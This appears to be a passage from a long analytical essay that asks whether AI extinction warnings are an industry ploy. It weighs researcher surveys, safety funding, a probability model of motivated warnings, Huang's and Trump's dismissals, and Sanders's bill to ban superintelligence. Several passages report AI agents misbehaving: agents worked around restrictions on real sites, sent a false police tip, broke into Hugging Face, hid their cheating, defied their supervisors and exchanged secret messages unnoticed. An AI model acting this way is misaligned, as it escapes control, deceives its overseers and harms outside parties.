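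Coxon also disputed the idea that insiders exaggerate, writing in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Outsiders can't check what people say in private, but Coxon had just accused both former employers of gambling with people's lives and had little reason to help them.

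Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Alexander counts him among the experts with no tie to a big company, but that has been true only since he left. Bengio, an academic, began campaigning in the same year. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, plays the danger down and says he isn't worried. He has the largest commercial interest of the three, since he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

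Estimates of the danger differ in what they measure as well as in size:

| Speaker | Link to AI companies | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Works at Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | Works at Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction, no date |
| Marcus Williams | Works at OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a joint slowdown |
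| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Everyone dies, no date |
| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 | 50% | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches human level |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | About 80% | AI kills everyone, no date |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10% to 50% | AI destroys humanity, no date |

Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives Williams's estimate, and Irving (2026) gives his own in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. The figures for Christiano, Kokotajlo and Hinton come from Alexander. Christiano has since grown more worried about the immediate future. Chivers (2026) quotes him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm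 Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* as seeing a "meaningful risk" that people will lose control irreversibly "in the very near term".

The people who have left AI companies give estimates at least as high as those of most who stayed. But these seven became known for their alarm, so their estimates don't show what a typical researcher thinks.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Alexander's first argument against a corporate plot is that experts without ties to big companies are as worried as those with them. His evidence is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*.

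In the 2023 round of their survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question was how likely AI was to one day wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The question had no deadline and included futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

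*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered that question. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. AI Impacts also asked other respondents slightly different versions of the question. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

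According to Alexander, 1,580 researchers took part in the 2024 round of the survey, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Concern may have risen since 2023 or stayed the same, because one wording of the question had already produced a figure of 51 per cent that year.

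A more recent survey had a similar result. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The question was about policy, so someone could answer yes because of unemployment or cyberattacks rather than extinction.

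Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. Researchers who care about the subject may be more willing to answer, and AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds much of the research on AI safety. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a possible bias in the other direction, because such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

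Respondents are also very sensitive to wording. When AI Impacts asked about the "full automation of labor" and about machines able to do most jobs as well as a typical person, the median dates were more than 69 years apart. If describing a similar achievement slightly differently can change the answer that much, an estimate of 5 per cent for something that has never happened must be very rough. The survey still shows that the worry is common among people who don't work for AI companies.

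That is a smaller claim than Alexander's, and other studies cast doubt on the larger one. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than company staff that it would lead to explosive progress. Company staff may know more because they see new models first, or they may be influenced by their employers' ambitions.

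The team that ran a British survey of AI researchers complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drowned out a wide range of opinion (Tech Brew, 2025). Critics of the warnings would agree, though some of those powerful people dismiss the danger.

Experts who fear a catastrophe don't necessarily neglect the harms that populists care about. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, seeing the group's answers between rounds. They judged five risks more than 10 per cent likely to turn catastrophic by 2030 even if people took practical precautions. One was inequality and unemployment, and another was the centralisation of power. The other three were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm. "Catastrophic" here meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses,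 which is far short of extinction.

AI models are not a neutral source either. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10 per cent. About a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating what people had said. Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than American ones, which slightly weakens the idea that extinction warnings are an American sales pitch.

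### What executives said earlier, and what others say now

Alexander's second argument is that the company heads feared AI before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, Amodei, who did not then work in technology, took part in a debate about strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on AI extinction. In the 62-page transcript, Amodei discusses the danger of superintelligence, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

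Amodei's interest in cooperation predates his proposal for a joint slowdown. In a July 2017 podcast, when he worked at OpenAI, he said he hoped the organisations building AI could cooperate on safety. That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories form a coalition, which might eventually work with an international body similar to NATO, to avoid a "catastrophic" race. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise money and win.

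This history makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented the fear, or the remedy, to prepare for a share sale in 2026. It is weaker evidence about the timing and emphasis of what he says now, since he could use an old and sincere belief when it suits him. His reputation for worrying about AI also probably helped him start Anthropic, because investors who shared his fears led its first funding round in 2021.

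Sam Altman's statements have followed OpenAI's interests more closely. In February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI was founded, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June he joked that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think people would go extinct, and his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. Altman gave up the warnings just as OpenAI's sales took off, which would be odd if they were a sales technique.

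Many other technology executives have never warned that AI could cause human extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Mark Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and chose "more hysterical". In late 2024 nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Elon Musk was the only one of their leaders to say plainly that AI threatened human existence.

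The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI. He tried to influence public talk about extinction because of its effect on regulation, as the intent version of the argument predicts, but he wanted less of it.

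### Investors who pay for safety research

Critics answer that the outsiders aren't as independent as they look, because some of the money behind AI safety research comes from Anthropic's early investors. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, led the company's first funding round of $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in that round. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and spent roughly $50 million on AI safety in 2023. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away about $34 million in 2025, most of it for work on AI.

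These sums are large for a small field. The money also reaches some of the people Alexander presents as independent. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy are among the donors to LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Bengio launched in 2025 with about $30 million. A critic may fairly ask whether researchers would criticize the people who fund them.

The sums are tiny beside the value of Anthropic, but the donors could still have a financial motive. A donor who owned Anthropic shares worth $10 billion and gave $50 million a year to safety research would recover the money if the gifts raised the share price by half a per cent a year. Moskovitz reportedly moved his shares, then worth more than $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. He can no longer spend the gains on himself, but the amount he can give away still depends on Anthropic's success.

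The causes donors fund are better evidence of their motives than the amounts they give. An investor who wanted to enrich Anthropic would fund research that makes Claude more reliable and avoid campaigns against the company's plans. But Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has demanded a pause in training the largest models and a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute wants governments to forbid work that Anthropic's business depends on.

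Some people in the safety field complain of a different influence. They resent that donors and activists from the same circles gave early money and talent to two of the leading AI companies, and some doubt that Open Philanthropy would now fund a blunt critic like Kokotajlo. If they are right, the money influences the field on the companies' behalf, but it does so by making the field more moderate, which would reduce the number of frightening statements.

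Nobody has measured whether grants change what researchers conclude about extinction. Researchers could do this by comparing studies by source of funding, as medical researchers have done with drug trials. They found that trials paid for by manufacturers more often favour the manufacturer's drug. A similar comparison for AI would need to separate grants that changed researchers' minds from grants to people who were already worried.

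### When a motive should lower trust

A financial motive doesn't make a warning false. Anthropic would gain if people believed that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is careful, and both might be true. But a motive affects how much listeners should learn from a warning, because a warning is informative only if the speaker would be less likely to give it without a real danger.

The effect can be calculated. Suppose a listener starts by thinking that the danger has a 5 per cent chance of being serious. If a speaker would give a warning with probability *a* when the danger is serious and with probability *b* when it isn't, then after hearing the warning the listener should put the chance at

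0.05*a* / (0.05*a* + 0.95*b*)

The probabilities in these examples are invented:

| Speaker | Would warn if the danger is serious (*a*) | Would warn if it isn't (*b*) | Chance after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain or lose | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Gains from warning either way | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Loses money by warning | 50% | 2% | 57% |

If a speaker would warn of a danger whether or not it was real, a listener who put the risk at 5 per cent before the warning should still put it at 5 per cent afterwards. Critics are therefore mistaken when they treat an executive's motive as proof that the danger is invented, because the motive is a reason to ignore the warning, not to lower the estimate. A warning is the strongest evidence when the speaker loses by giving it, which is why Coxon and Kokotajlo attracted so much attention.

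Most people who warn of AI extinction have read the same books and talked to one another, so a thousand signatures are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate investigations.

A speaker's motive matters most when nobody else can check the claim, such as when a company describes a model it hasn't released. Readers can examine a public argument themselves. Financial motives are also a reason to doubt reassurances, since an executive whose company would suffer under strict rules has as much reason to call the danger a fantasy as a rival may have to exaggerate it.

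### How likely the danger has to be

Whether the warnings distract people from something more important depends on how likely extinction is. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction within ten years amounts to 83 million expected deaths, or 8.3 million a year. A 0.01 per cent chance amounts to 83,000 a year. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, which equals the expected toll from a roughly 0.14 per cent chance of extinction over the decade.

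Hubinger's estimate is about 70 times that break-even figure. People who share it will find it odd to call the warnings a distraction, while those who put the chance at one in a million will find the attention absurd. Most present harms from AI don't kill people, so comparing deaths also leaves out much of what critics want the public to notice, such as unfair policing and lost livelihoods.

The critics' case is stronger if the warnings frighten people who can't affect the outcome, because attention is useful only if it reduces the danger. Critics are also right to ask where the probability of disaster comes from, because multiplying a probability by the size of the harm can justify almost any worry if the imagined disaster is big enough.

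### Is the danger a fiction?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the magazine *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the threat a story that the AI industry has imposed. He thinks that arguing about probabilities already concedes too much. In his view, journalists assumed that the people who make the technology must know best, and hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. He blames a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and an industry that cultivates the myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks some of these men now believe the myth.

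Ball is right to advise looking at where a claim comes from, since company staff have no special skill at predicting the future of humanity. But explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is untrue, and the fear did not begin with the industry. As Ball notes, Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom voiced it years ago. Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company, told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

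Richard Seymour disbelieves the warnings because of how language models work. He compares a model's goals to a thermostat's, and in Jacobin he describes the model as a fixed function that runs when somebody uses it and does not persist between uses.

El Louadi (2025), a management scholar at the University of Tunis, wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years after I. J. Good described runaway self-improvement, nobody had observed it, an AI with its own strategic awareness, or a lethal alignment failure. He concluded that the extinction thesis mainly distracts from surveillance and the concentration of computing power. To show that progress was slowing, he pointed out that research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. But the exam has a maximum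 score, so gains must shrink as models approach it. The sixty-year record is also poor evidence, because machines could not hold a conversation for the first fifty-five of those years.

Hendrix (2026) mentions in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all intruded on outside systems within a few months in 2026. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had acted on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Fortune* reported that in one case a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

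Companies don't usually interrupt their own research for publicity, which weakens any suspicion that they were advertising their models' cunning. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios. The victims were also outsiders, and the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

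These incidents don't refute Seymour's view that the models lack an inner life, but they make it less relevant to safety. When a restriction blocked the agents, they looked for another way to reach their target, which a thermostat doesn't do when it can't warm a room. This makes the agents hard to control whether or not anyone calls the target a goal. Developers also run agents for hours and let them store notes, so a model's stopping between uses offers little protection.

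The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still pursuing a test score that people had set, and people could shut them down. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says a more serious loss of control might involve agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. His employer has an interest in the subject, so his opinion that this is "entirely possible" should count for less than an observed case. An agent that kept itself running on money it had earned, after its developer had tried to stop it, would be far stronger evidence than the break-ins of 2026.

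## The same charge from Nvidia and the White House

Some of the people who profit most from AI also call extinction warnings self-interested. Marc Andreessen, an investor who later helped fund Leading the Future, did so in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. In his version of Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Andreessen also dismissed professional safety researchers as "paid to be doomers".

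Andreessen's own firm invests in start-ups, which licensing might have kept out of the market. In his essay, he also rejected the populists' premise about who gains. He argued that the owner of a powerful technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, so the benefits spread to customers. He wanted large companies, start-ups and open-source developers to be free to build as fast as they could.

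### Huang's remarks from July to September 2026

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Axios (2026) in an interview published on 23 July that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". OpenAI had disclosed its agents' escape two days earlier. Huang said some companies hoped the government would create "regulations to their advantage", but did not name them. Anthropic and OpenAI, the obvious candidates, both run their models on Nvidia's processors.

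On 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Two months later, Toscano made much the same accusation when he compared AI companies to racketeers. The accusation doesn't fit Coxon, who was leaving the industry's most valuable start-up and had no security product to sell. By October, Nvidia was itself stepping in to prevent more breaches by AI agents, according to Hong (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*.

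Huang sounded milder on 14 September at the All-In Summit, an investor-run conference in Los Angeles. He praised Coxon's courage and said that companies that felt out of control should pace themselves. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, dates this advice to August, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, written the day after the event, places it at the summit. On 15 September, while Dario Amodei was in San Francisco repeating his call for a slowdown, Huang's advice was "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

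In a CBS interview broadcast on 20 September, he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at "0%". *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying that the warnings made no sense to him coming from the people who gave them, so those people must have ulterior reasons, though he didn't know what these were. He offered one clue, saying that the companies were not asking for more laws but "to be relieved of the laws we do have".

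He was right about antitrust law, because Amodei had written that companies would need a waiver to coordinate their pace. Huang also complained to the podcast host Ezra Klein that chief executives wanted relief from product liability law. That complaint doesn't fit Amodei's November proposals, which would leave companies open to lawsuits.

The interview with Klein came out on 23 September. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reports that Huang called fears of extinction a distraction, whereas TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) applies the word to calls for new AI rules. Either way, he seems to have meant a distraction from engineering. Populists who use the word mean that the warnings distract from lost jobs, pollution and profits.

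Dina considers "pace themselves" and "as fast as we can" opposites. The two positions are easier to reconcile if each company judges its own products, going fast when they are ready and stopping when they aren't. Huang told Klein that if the labs could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He consistently opposed a slowdown agreed among the companies or imposed by a new law.

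Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Bomey that Huang was "talking his own book", meaning that his opinions suit his investments, but was also a genuine optimist. Seymour similarly says that the people who give the warnings are sincere and profit from their beliefs.

### Trump's call and his advisers

Donald Trump phoned while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit, and Huang put him on speakerphone. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump said, adding that the robots would not take over. Huang didn't argue with him. Dina stresses that Huang never adopted the word "hoax", but PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* quotes him telling Trump, "you saw through all of that".

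Trump named different beneficiaries, saying that opposition to AI helped people who didn't want it to happen, who might be "political people" or China. He therefore saw the warnings as a weapon against his government rather than a business strategy. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that he then criticised states that refuse permits for data centres, which he called "the oil of the next 20, 25 years".

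Two days before the call, David Sacks, one of the podcast's presenters and an adviser to Trump, had described the companies' request for a slowdown as a bid for regulatory capture. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, made a similar point on Fox News, saying that the laboratories can simply stop if they think their products are dangerous, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋炮轰AI大佬“危言耸听* (2026).

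Klein put to Huang the laboratories' answer that competition makes it very hard for any company to slow down alone. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that more than 1,300 of their employees had signed by then, makes this argument. Huang replied, "These are companies with agency", and said nobody was pushing them to launch untested products. Yet he had warned on CBS that China would gain the lead if American laboratories slowed down, which is the same argument applied to countries. If a rival's progress is a good reason for the United States to keep going, it is also a reason for Anthropic to keep going, and a company that asks for a joint slowdown need not be hiding anything.

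### Huang's scientific reasons

Huang says the warnings have no basis in science, and he gives reasons that don't depend on anybody's motives. The first is the record of earlier forecasts. 龙 (2026), in *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠*, lists the examples he gave in Los Angeles:

- AI would replace radiologists within five years, but hospitals now need more of them than ever.
- AI would write 90 per cent of code within six to twelve months.
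- Half of entry-level jobs would disappear within six to nine months.
- The language models GPT-2 and Llama 3 were too dangerous to release.

The radiologist example is a good one, because Geoffrey Hinton once advised medical schools to stop training radiologists. The code example is weaker, because Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI was writing most of its production code, so that forecast was early rather than absurd. None of the four forecasts was about extinction. They are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they are little evidence of whether people could control a system much more capable than today's.

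Huang's second reason is that the estimates aren't scientific. When Klein asked him about Hinton's, a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes societal collapse (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*), Huang said, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton largely agrees. He told CNN in August that such figures amount to a "wild guess". But if there isn't enough evidence to calculate 10 per cent, there isn't enough to calculate Huang's zero either. His zero also covers only the years to 2030. It contradicts Coxon, who wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but not Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of more than 10 per cent runs until about 2036.

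Huang's third reason is that the term "recursive self-improvement," which names something Amodei and others fear, covers a collection of sensible methods. A model can learn from examples, store skills, review its mistakes and train on data that other models produce. Engineers can update a small add-on without retraining the whole model, then later retrain the model with what it has learned. Huang says a company may do all this internally but must still test the result before releasing a product.

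A check before release would not have stopped the July incident, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. Huang said in the Klein interview that the escape had revealed two engineering problems, according to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026). One was containment, meaning that testers must isolate agents properly. The other was alignment, which to Huang means making clear to an agent that it may not take certain routes to its goal. Most researchers who fear extinction would accept that description, but they disagree with Huang about how hard alignment is, especially for a superintelligence.

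### How a slowdown would affect chipmakers and model developers

A chipmaker's sales depend mostly on how fast its customers expand. Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 processors, replaces a fifth of them every year and expands by half. It buys 70,000 processors that year. If AI development slows and the company expands by only a fifth, it buys 40,000. The chipmaker's sales fall by 43 per cent, even though the cloud company has more computing power than before. If the cloud company stops expanding, it buys only 20,000 replacements, and the chipmaker's sales fall by 71 per cent.

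A leading model developer can earn money from the models it already has. Suppose one takes in $100 million, spends $60 million on running its models for customers and $70 million on developing new ones, losing $30 million. If every developer halves its spending on new models, this one makes a profit of $5 million. If it slowed down alone, it might lose customers.

The real gain from a joint slowdown would be smaller than in the example. Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon minimum payments, although it could use the spare capacity to serve more customers. Shareholders who paid for rapid growth might also lose money even as the company's finances improved. A slowdown would have both benefits and drawbacks for a developer, but it would be almost entirely bad for a chipmaker. Investors seem to have agreed, since Nvidia's shares fell on the first trading day after Amodei's essay.

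Huang does support outside auditors, and stricter testing would cost Nvidia nothing. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into checking its designs and 20 per cent into making them, while most laboratories put 80 per cent into making their models more capable. He expects the laboratories to reverse that balance, and says the computing power they use for evaluation could grow tenfold. If a laboratory now used 20 units of computing for evaluation and 80 for everything else, a tenfold increase in evaluation would raise its total from 100 units to 280.

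The table gives rough estimates of how three policies would likely affect four kinds of firm. The effects would depend on how each rule was written.

| Firm | Joint slowdown in training | More testing, no slowdown | Local limits on data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Loses orders | Gains orders | Loses orders |
| Cloud company | Spends less, keeps its existing rents | Rents out more computing | Cannot expand as planned, but its existing sites gain value |
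| Leading developer | Spends less on new models, grows more slowly | Pays a small share of its revenue | Pays more for computing |
| Developer further behind | Catches up if the rule spares it | Pays a larger share of its revenue | Pays more for computing |

Some companies fall into several rows. Google develops models, rents out computing and designs its own processors. Nvidia publishes open-source models and owns shares in Anthropic and in Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into. But sales matter much more to Nvidia than its stakes in customers do. "We put in one, and a hundred comes back in," Huang told the Goldman Sachs conference.

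It is therefore wrong to say that Big Tech as a whole gains from warnings that come with a request to slow down. Huang's conduct is also evidence against the theory that extinction warnings are good advertising. Nvidia sells processors to nearly every AI developer, so it would gain as much as anyone from making AI look powerful, yet Huang has spent months attacking the warnings.

### Do left-wing critics help Nvidia?

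The populists and the executives agree about whom the warnings serve, but they want opposite things from the government.

| | Economic populists | Huang, Sacks and Andreessen |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from the warnings | Leading model developers and, for Toscano, chipmakers | Leading model developers |
| How they gain | Publicity, investment and favourable rules | Protection from competitors, relief from existing law and, for Huang, sales of security products |
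| Who loses | Workers, neighbours of data centres and people whom AI treats unfairly | Start-ups, chipmakers and the United States in its race with China |
| What should follow | Tax the companies, break them up or stop them | Leave them alone, apart from enforcing existing law |

Proving that Amodei's warnings were entirely selfish would not settle which conclusion is right. That depends on whether the industry is harming people now, which the populists have to show separately.

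Defenders of the warnings can use the effect version of the distraction argument against the critics who make it. If a claim's beneficiaries matter more than its author's beliefs, then calling the warnings hype serves Nvidia, because it weakens the case for a slowdown that would reduce Nvidia's orders. The critics' writings contain several answers. Nolan Higdon attacks utopian promises about AI and doomsday threats in the same article. Merchant treats Trump's nationalist story as propaganda too. Toscano counts Nvidia among the racketeers. Marx wants rules against environmental damage, which would make it harder to build the data centres that house Nvidia's processors.

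These answers show that the critics are not on Nvidia's side, but they may still help it. A town that bans a data centre may only move the order for processors to another town, while a joint slowdown would reduce orders everywhere. When Marx calls loss of control a delusion, he undermines the case for a slowdown, which is the policy Nvidia has most reason to fear and could also restrain the companies he opposes.

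Huang gives populists a reason to reconsider the distraction argument. He told Klein that alarmism was hurting the industry and reducing its local support. If he is right, the extinction warnings are increasing opposition to data centres, whereas the distraction argument predicts that they should weaken it. Huang has an interest in blaming his rivals for opposition that his own customers' electricity use helped to cause, and voters mostly gave water, power and noise as their reasons. But he had good reason to notice if the warnings were diverting the public from Nvidia's business, and he complained instead that they were making its customers' work harder.

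## Populists who accept the extinction warnings

Jensen Huang complained that alarm about AI was reducing public support for the industry, which is what some American populists want. Bernie Sanders attacks AI profits as fiercely as any writer who calls the extinction warnings a distraction, but he believes the warnings. On the right, Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Donald Trump, has been on the same conference programme as Sanders. Neither man treats extinction and corporate greed as competing concerns, and Sanders says greed is a large part of why the danger exists.

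### How greed would make the danger worse

In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders writes that Congress has not regulated AI because the industry has spent more than $185 million to prevent it. He also writes that a few billionaires, "eager to increase their wealth and power", are rushing ahead with a technology that will transform humanity. In his account, money both gives companies a reason to hurry and keeps politicians from slowing them down.

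Economists would say the hurry creates an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. In an invented example, a company worth $2 trillion can earn another $500 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 per cent risk of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is about $20 billion, and releasing early looks worthwhile to them. The expected cost to everyone is $1 trillion, twice what the company gains.

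The example explains why a company might risk a terrible accident, but it explains less well why one would risk extinction. Executives and shareholders would die too, and no profit would make up for that. A greedy executive would therefore have to disbelieve the danger or think that a competitor will build the same thing anyway. Jacob Coxon described this pressure from competitors when he left Anthropic. A law that binds every company at once would address it, and Sanders proposed one in September 2026.

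### From data centres to superintelligence

Sanders at first listed extinction as one of many concerns about AI. His earlier article for *The Guardian*, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, began with the economy, politics, war, emotional wellbeing, the environment and children, and then added a "very real fear" that AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. His articles for Fox News were about work. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, he told its readers that AI would probably take their jobs. The Independent reported that when Bill Gates predicted people "won't be needed for most things", Sanders asked how they would then get an income to feed their families.

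In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction of data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. The first finding in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophe. In a single bullet point, a companion document, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes Elon Musk as the wealthiest person alive, worth $826.6 billion, and quotes him saying that robots will replace all jobs and that AI is like "summoning the demon". A halt to construction would have addressed complaints about water and electricity as well as fears about ever more powerful models.

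In August, Sanders's office published a letter to the AI companies that reminded them of their promises. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, and Meta and OpenAI had made similar promises in 2025. Sanders described their failure to stop as a betrayal. The promises were conditional, though, and each company decides for itself whether it has met the condition. Sanders's office later claimed that no company had taken "meaningful steps," which is a slight overstatement because OpenAI paused parts of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

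The break-in gave Sanders his best evidence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. This counts against Richard Seymour's reading that the models simply did as they were told. Sanders's office added that more than 1,000 agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

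### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September. Its purpose, in the words of the press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, was to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Casar complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". The bill has five main parts, which Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise:

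- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Developers must pause work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models.
- The regulator, a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers, monitors leading systems from development onwards. It supervises the removal of dangerous abilities, such as defeating a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence.
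- A company that breaks or evades the rules faces a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. A person faces up to 20 years in prison.
- The United States seeks international agreements and uses tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

Much depends on the definition of superintelligence. A system qualifies if it can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by undermining the US government. It also qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or can easily be modified to do so.

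The second test covers far more than superintelligence in the usual sense, which is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every field. A court could decide that the best models of 2026, which already write most of the code at some laboratories, match people across a broad range of tasks. Selling them would then be illegal, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, because a pause on advanced AI would be almost redundant if the ban already covered today's models. Their press release describes systems that "surpass" human intelligence. A final law would need to settle whether the ban covers AI that matches people or only AI that surpasses them.

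Either reading would be expensive for the companies. Investors who value Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion are paying mostly for future growth, and the ban would outlaw the most ambitious version of that growth. The bill would probably cost model developers much more than the robot tax Sanders proposed in 2025. The bill offers much less to people AI already harms. None of its five parts concerns wages, electricity bills or discrimination, though the new agency might cover some of these in its rules on safe deployment.

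Sanders next arranged a briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The progressive news site Common Dreams listed three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, a safety researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Hinton, the chief witness, shares Sanders's distrust of the companies as well as his fear of AI, and has repeatedly called it a dangerous mistake to let profit-driven companies regulate themselves. The panel was one-sided, because all three speakers had warned of catastrophe for years and the list included nobody who argues, as Seymour and Emily Bender do, that the models lack the powers people fear.

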